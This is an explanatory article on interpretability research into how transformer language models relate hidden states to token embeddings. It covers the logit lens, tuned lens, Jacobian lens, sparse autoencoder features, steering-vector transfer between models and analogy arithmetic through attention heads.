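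The byte-based model kept its tokens' neighbours almost unchanged, so its first layers don't have to rearrange the tokens. It also predicted text better, with a validation loss about 2.5% lower, though Shravan doesn't think the preserved neighbours explain this. The comparison of layers used one trained copy of each model, and Shravan warns that the result may not hold for larger models.

A lower share of relatives among the nearest neighbours also doesn't prove that the model has lost the information, because new information about context can change a token's neighbours even if the old information remains in a few directions.

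### The logit lens

The best-known way to compare hidden states with token vectors is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It takes a hidden state from an earlier layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final normalisation and U to get a logit for every token.

The method works because of the same sum that made carry-over plausible. If we ignore normalisation, a token's final logit is:

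u_t · h_final = u_t · h_ℓ + u_t · (everything that later layers add)

The logit lens computes the first term and drops the second, which is the contribution of later layers. Near the end of the network, later layers add little, so the first term is close to the final logit. In early layers, the dropped term makes up most of the final logit.

nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The early layers sometimes gave nonsense and sometimes simple guesses. After "an aut", for example, the top token was at first "oreceptor" and only later "oregressive". By the middle layers, the model's eventual answer was usually among the top candidates.

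GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so applying the logit lens to an input embedding gives back roughly the same token. Right after the first layer, though, the input token was no longer at the top of the lens's list. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected early layers to resemble the input and late layers the output, with a gradual change in between.

An addendum to the post softened this conclusion because the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of 50,257, where chance would put it around 25,000. In one passage, " plasma" kept an especially high rank, perhaps because the model might have to copy a rare word later.

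In an untied model, the logit lens gives a meaningless result even for the input embedding, before any layer has changed it, because a token's rows in E and U are almost perpendicular. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the lens's top tokens in early layers were mostly outside the 1,000 most frequent. The paper's likely explanation is that there are tens of thousands of these less frequent tokens, which makes the early readings hard to trust.

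### Missing information or different directions?

The logit lens could fail in early layers because the model hasn't computed its prediction yet, or because the relevant information lies along directions that don't match U. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) emphasises the second explanation, and describes early hidden states as not yet rotated into the output's coordinates.

The tuned lens helps distinguish the two explanations. For each layer, it learns a matrix A and a constant vector b that make the converted hidden state A h_ℓ + b predict the model's final output as well as possible through U. If the hidden state contains the information in other directions, this conversion can recover it.

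*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) compared the logit lens and the tuned lens in GPT-2 small. At layer 0, the logit lens's top token was correct 3.0% of the time and the tuned lens's 9.0%. Both reached 39.0% at layer 11, the last layer. A change of coordinates at layer 0 could therefore supply only 6 of the 36 points that the logit lens gained by layer 11. Most of the other 30 points probably reflect computation that the model hadn't done yet, though some of the information could already be present in a form that no linear map can extract.

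In middle layers, the conversion can make a bigger difference. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "the best of times" to "worst". With the logit lens, the parts that promote "worst" were visible only in layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, they appeared from layer 3, and a feed-forward unit in layer 5 corresponded to the word "opposite". However, because a tuned lens is trained to predict the output, it can pick up statistical cues that the model doesn't use.

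Lopardo and colleagues found that tuned-lens predictions at the input were further from the final predictions in the tied OLMo-1B (about 9.2 bits) than in the untied version (7.0 bits), even though a tied model's input embeddings already use the output's coordinates. They attribute this to the shared matrix suiting the output better than the input. Sharing coordinates may also help little, because the embedding of " run" is suited to predicting " run", but the model needs to predict the word that follows.

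### Carrying output directions back to earlier layers

If a token's output embedding isn't the right direction at an earlier layer, we can calculate which direction is. Suppose that a small change δ to the hidden state at layer ℓ changes the final hidden state by Jδ, where J is a matrix of derivatives known as the Jacobian. The change in token t's logit, again ignoring normalisation, is:

u_t · Jδ = (Jᵀu_t) · δ

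At layer ℓ, the direction that raises the logit fastest is therefore Jᵀu_t, which may be far from u_t. For example, suppose the state has two dimensions, u_t is (1, 0), and the later layers rotate every change by 90 degrees anticlockwise. Adding (1, 0) at layer ℓ changes the final state by (0, 1), which leaves the logit of t unchanged. Adding (0, −1) changes the final state by (1, 0), which raises the logit.

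The Jacobian lens uses this idea with a J averaged over many contexts and over effects on current and later positions. *U-Space* (2026) describes the logit lens as the special case in which J is the identity matrix, so a change to the hidden state reaches the end of the network unchanged. Because each layer adds to the hidden state, J is the identity plus the effects of the later layers. Those effects are small near the end of the network, which also helps explain why the logit lens suits late layers.

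The Jacobian lens gives one direction per token at every layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that these directions are most informative in a limited range of layers. *U-Space* puts that range between the first third of the network and the final layers, and takes its readings two-thirds of the way through, at layer 40 of 60 in one model. An average Jacobian is only an approximation, because the real effect of a change depends on the text.

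### Learned features and token vectors

A hidden state as a whole can be unlike any token vector even if some of its components closely match token vectors. Sparse autoencoders can be used to check for such matches. Each autoencoder feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The encoder vector's dot product with the hidden state determines whether the feature is active, and the decoder vector represents the feature's contribution to the hidden state.

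In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compared the encoder vectors with the rows of E and the decoder vectors with the rows of U. They counted a feature as matching if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens.

In the untied Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the first layers matched tokens in E, but almost none did after the first third of the network. Matches with U followed the opposite pattern, rising from near zero to over 50% in the last layer. Comparing features only with U would therefore have missed the early features that detect input tokens.

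In the tied models Gemma 2 2B and 9B, matches were common in the first layers, rarer in the middle and common again at the end. This is the pattern nostalgebraist had expected from GPT-2's hidden states. In the output comparison, an average of 24% of the features matched tokens in the 2B model and 26% in the 9B model.

The percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose by hand from a reference layer in each model, but the changes with depth stayed much the same under other thresholds. The spelling requirement also makes the test stricter than a test for concepts. A feature with the top tokens " freezer", " ice" and " chilled" passed, but a feature for a broad idea expressed by very different words could easily fail. The middle layers may therefore contain many concepts that don't match any small group of tokens.

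To test whether matching features affect the output, Liu and Deng removed them one at a time and measured the logit of the feature's best token. In 88–100% of comparisons, the logit changed more than when they removed an equally large contribution from a non-matching feature. Removing a matching feature typically changed the logit by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a non-matching one. In the last layers, much of this effect is simple arithmetic, because the removed vector is close to u_t.

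In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that respond to just one word and its variants. In GPT-2 small, 364 of the 294,912 features across all layers met their criteria, or about 0.12%. (The paper reports 1.48% because it divides by the number of features in one layer.) The decoder vectors of these features had an average cosine of 0.67 with their token's embedding, compared with 0.39 for other features. The logit lens returned the right token 89% of the time for these features, compared with 12% for the others. The cosine and logit lens results aren't independent, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits.

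Of the 364 features, 91% came from layer 0. GPT-2's autoencoder for layer 0 works on the hidden state before the first block, which is only the token's embedding plus a vector for its position, so the close match mostly reflects E itself. The autoencoder one block later learned very different directions. About 87% of the features from layer 0 had no counterpart there with a cosine above 0.3, while only 16% lacked one at the following step. Much of the rearranging therefore happens in the first block, which fits the sudden change that nostalgebraist saw.

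Features close to token embeddings exist in deeper layers and have some influence. Cho and colleagues selected such features by their cosines with E and removed them in seven combinations of model and autoencoder. The token's logit fell significantly in 178 of the 208 layers tested, but the effect was typically small. For ordinary nouns, about half of the features, the logit fell by 0.06 on average, which lowers a token's odds by about 6%. The effects also varied with the method used to train the autoencoder, so they don't depend on the model alone.

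### Moving a steering vector between models

The strongest evidence for a practical link between U and hidden states comes from steering. Lee, Weber and colleagues first checked whether related models arrange their tokens in the same way. They took the same 20,000 tokens from each model in a family, computed the cosine between every pair, and correlated these cosines across models. The correlations were high between GPT-2 models, lower between Gemma 2 models, and close to 1 between Llama 3 models and their instruction-tuned versions.

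For the untied Llama 3 models, the correlations with other models were high in U but low in E. We would expect this if much of each input embedding is left over from its random initialization, which differs between models.

The models' embedding matrices agree more closely among near neighbours. When the researchers approximated each token's embedding as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, most tokens had very similar weights across models, even in Llama 3's input matrices.

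Lee and colleagues then used the output embeddings to translate steering vectors between models. Using 100,000 tokens, they fitted a matrix A that best converts one model's output embeddings into another's. Multiplying a steering vector from the first model by A gives a vector of the right width for the second. They used no hidden states to fit A, so the translation should fail if directions in the middle of the network are unrelated to U.

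In most cases, the translated vectors had effects similar to those of the second model's own vectors. The Llama 3 tests measured how often the model chose answers that showed each of seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal. In GPT-2, translated vectors reduced toxic text on 1,199 prompts. The tokens closest to the translated vectors also made sense. For example, a layer-14 vector for short-sighted choices, moved from the 8B to the 3B Llama, was close to "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate".

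This shows that U and the hidden states share some structure, but a steering vector can work even if its direction is only partly right, because researchers can compensate by making it longer. There is also a theoretical reason to expect errors, since hidden states and output embeddings need different conversions unless A is a rotation or reflection. The dual geometry of the previous section suggests that this difference could matter. A useful control would be to fit A after shuffling the second model's tokens and measure how much of the steering effect remains.

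The same study's measure of local dimension offers weaker evidence of structure. Local dimension here is the number of perpendicular directions needed to account for 95% of the variance among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. In GPT-2 medium it was 508 for "56", whose neighbours are other numbers, 577 for "police" and 635 for the fragment "oit". It averaged 605 for random vectors surrounded by real tokens. These counts are far below the model's 1,024 dimensions mostly because of the method, since a purely random cloud of points gave 611, so only the differences between tokens are informative.

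### Word arithmetic through attention heads

Researchers can use attention heads to find out which directions the layers respond to. Each head multiplies the hidden states it receives by two matrices, whose product determines what the head copies to other positions. In Llama 2 7B, Feucht and colleagues used concept heads, which copy a word's meaning, and token heads, which copy its exact form.

For each kind of head, Feucht and colleagues added up the matrices of the 80 strongest heads and multiplied hidden states by the sum. They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the answer should be Beijing. They got the hidden state for each place by putting its name after "She travelled to".

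For analogies about capitals, accuracy was 47% with unmodified hidden states and 80% with the concept heads' matrix, which is about as good as the model's own answers after five examples. For changes of form, such as from "code" to "coding", Feucht and colleagues report that the token heads' matrix raised accuracy from about 30% to about 80%. Adding up the matrices of all the heads, rather than only the selected ones, worked less well on most tasks.

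The scores aren't directly comparable with those from older analogy tests. The candidate answers were limited to words in the same task, which makes the right answer easier to find. But the words in the question were also allowed as answers, and they were often the ones that beat the right answer. This kind of arithmetic can't work for antonyms, because "possible" minus "impossible" would have to equal "impossible" minus "possible".

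The relations took up only a small part of the space. Accuracy held up when the researchers kept just the 256 strongest of the matrix's 4,096 dimensions. Ordinary cosines between hidden states include every dimension, which could explain why meaningful relations look weak by that measure. This could also explain some of the decline in Shravan's word families, since the family information might survive in a few directions that token heads use.

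Multiplying the rows of E by the same matrices would show whether the embeddings already contain these relations or the layers have to compute them first. But a poor result would be hard to interpret, because these heads normally receive hidden states that earlier layers have changed.
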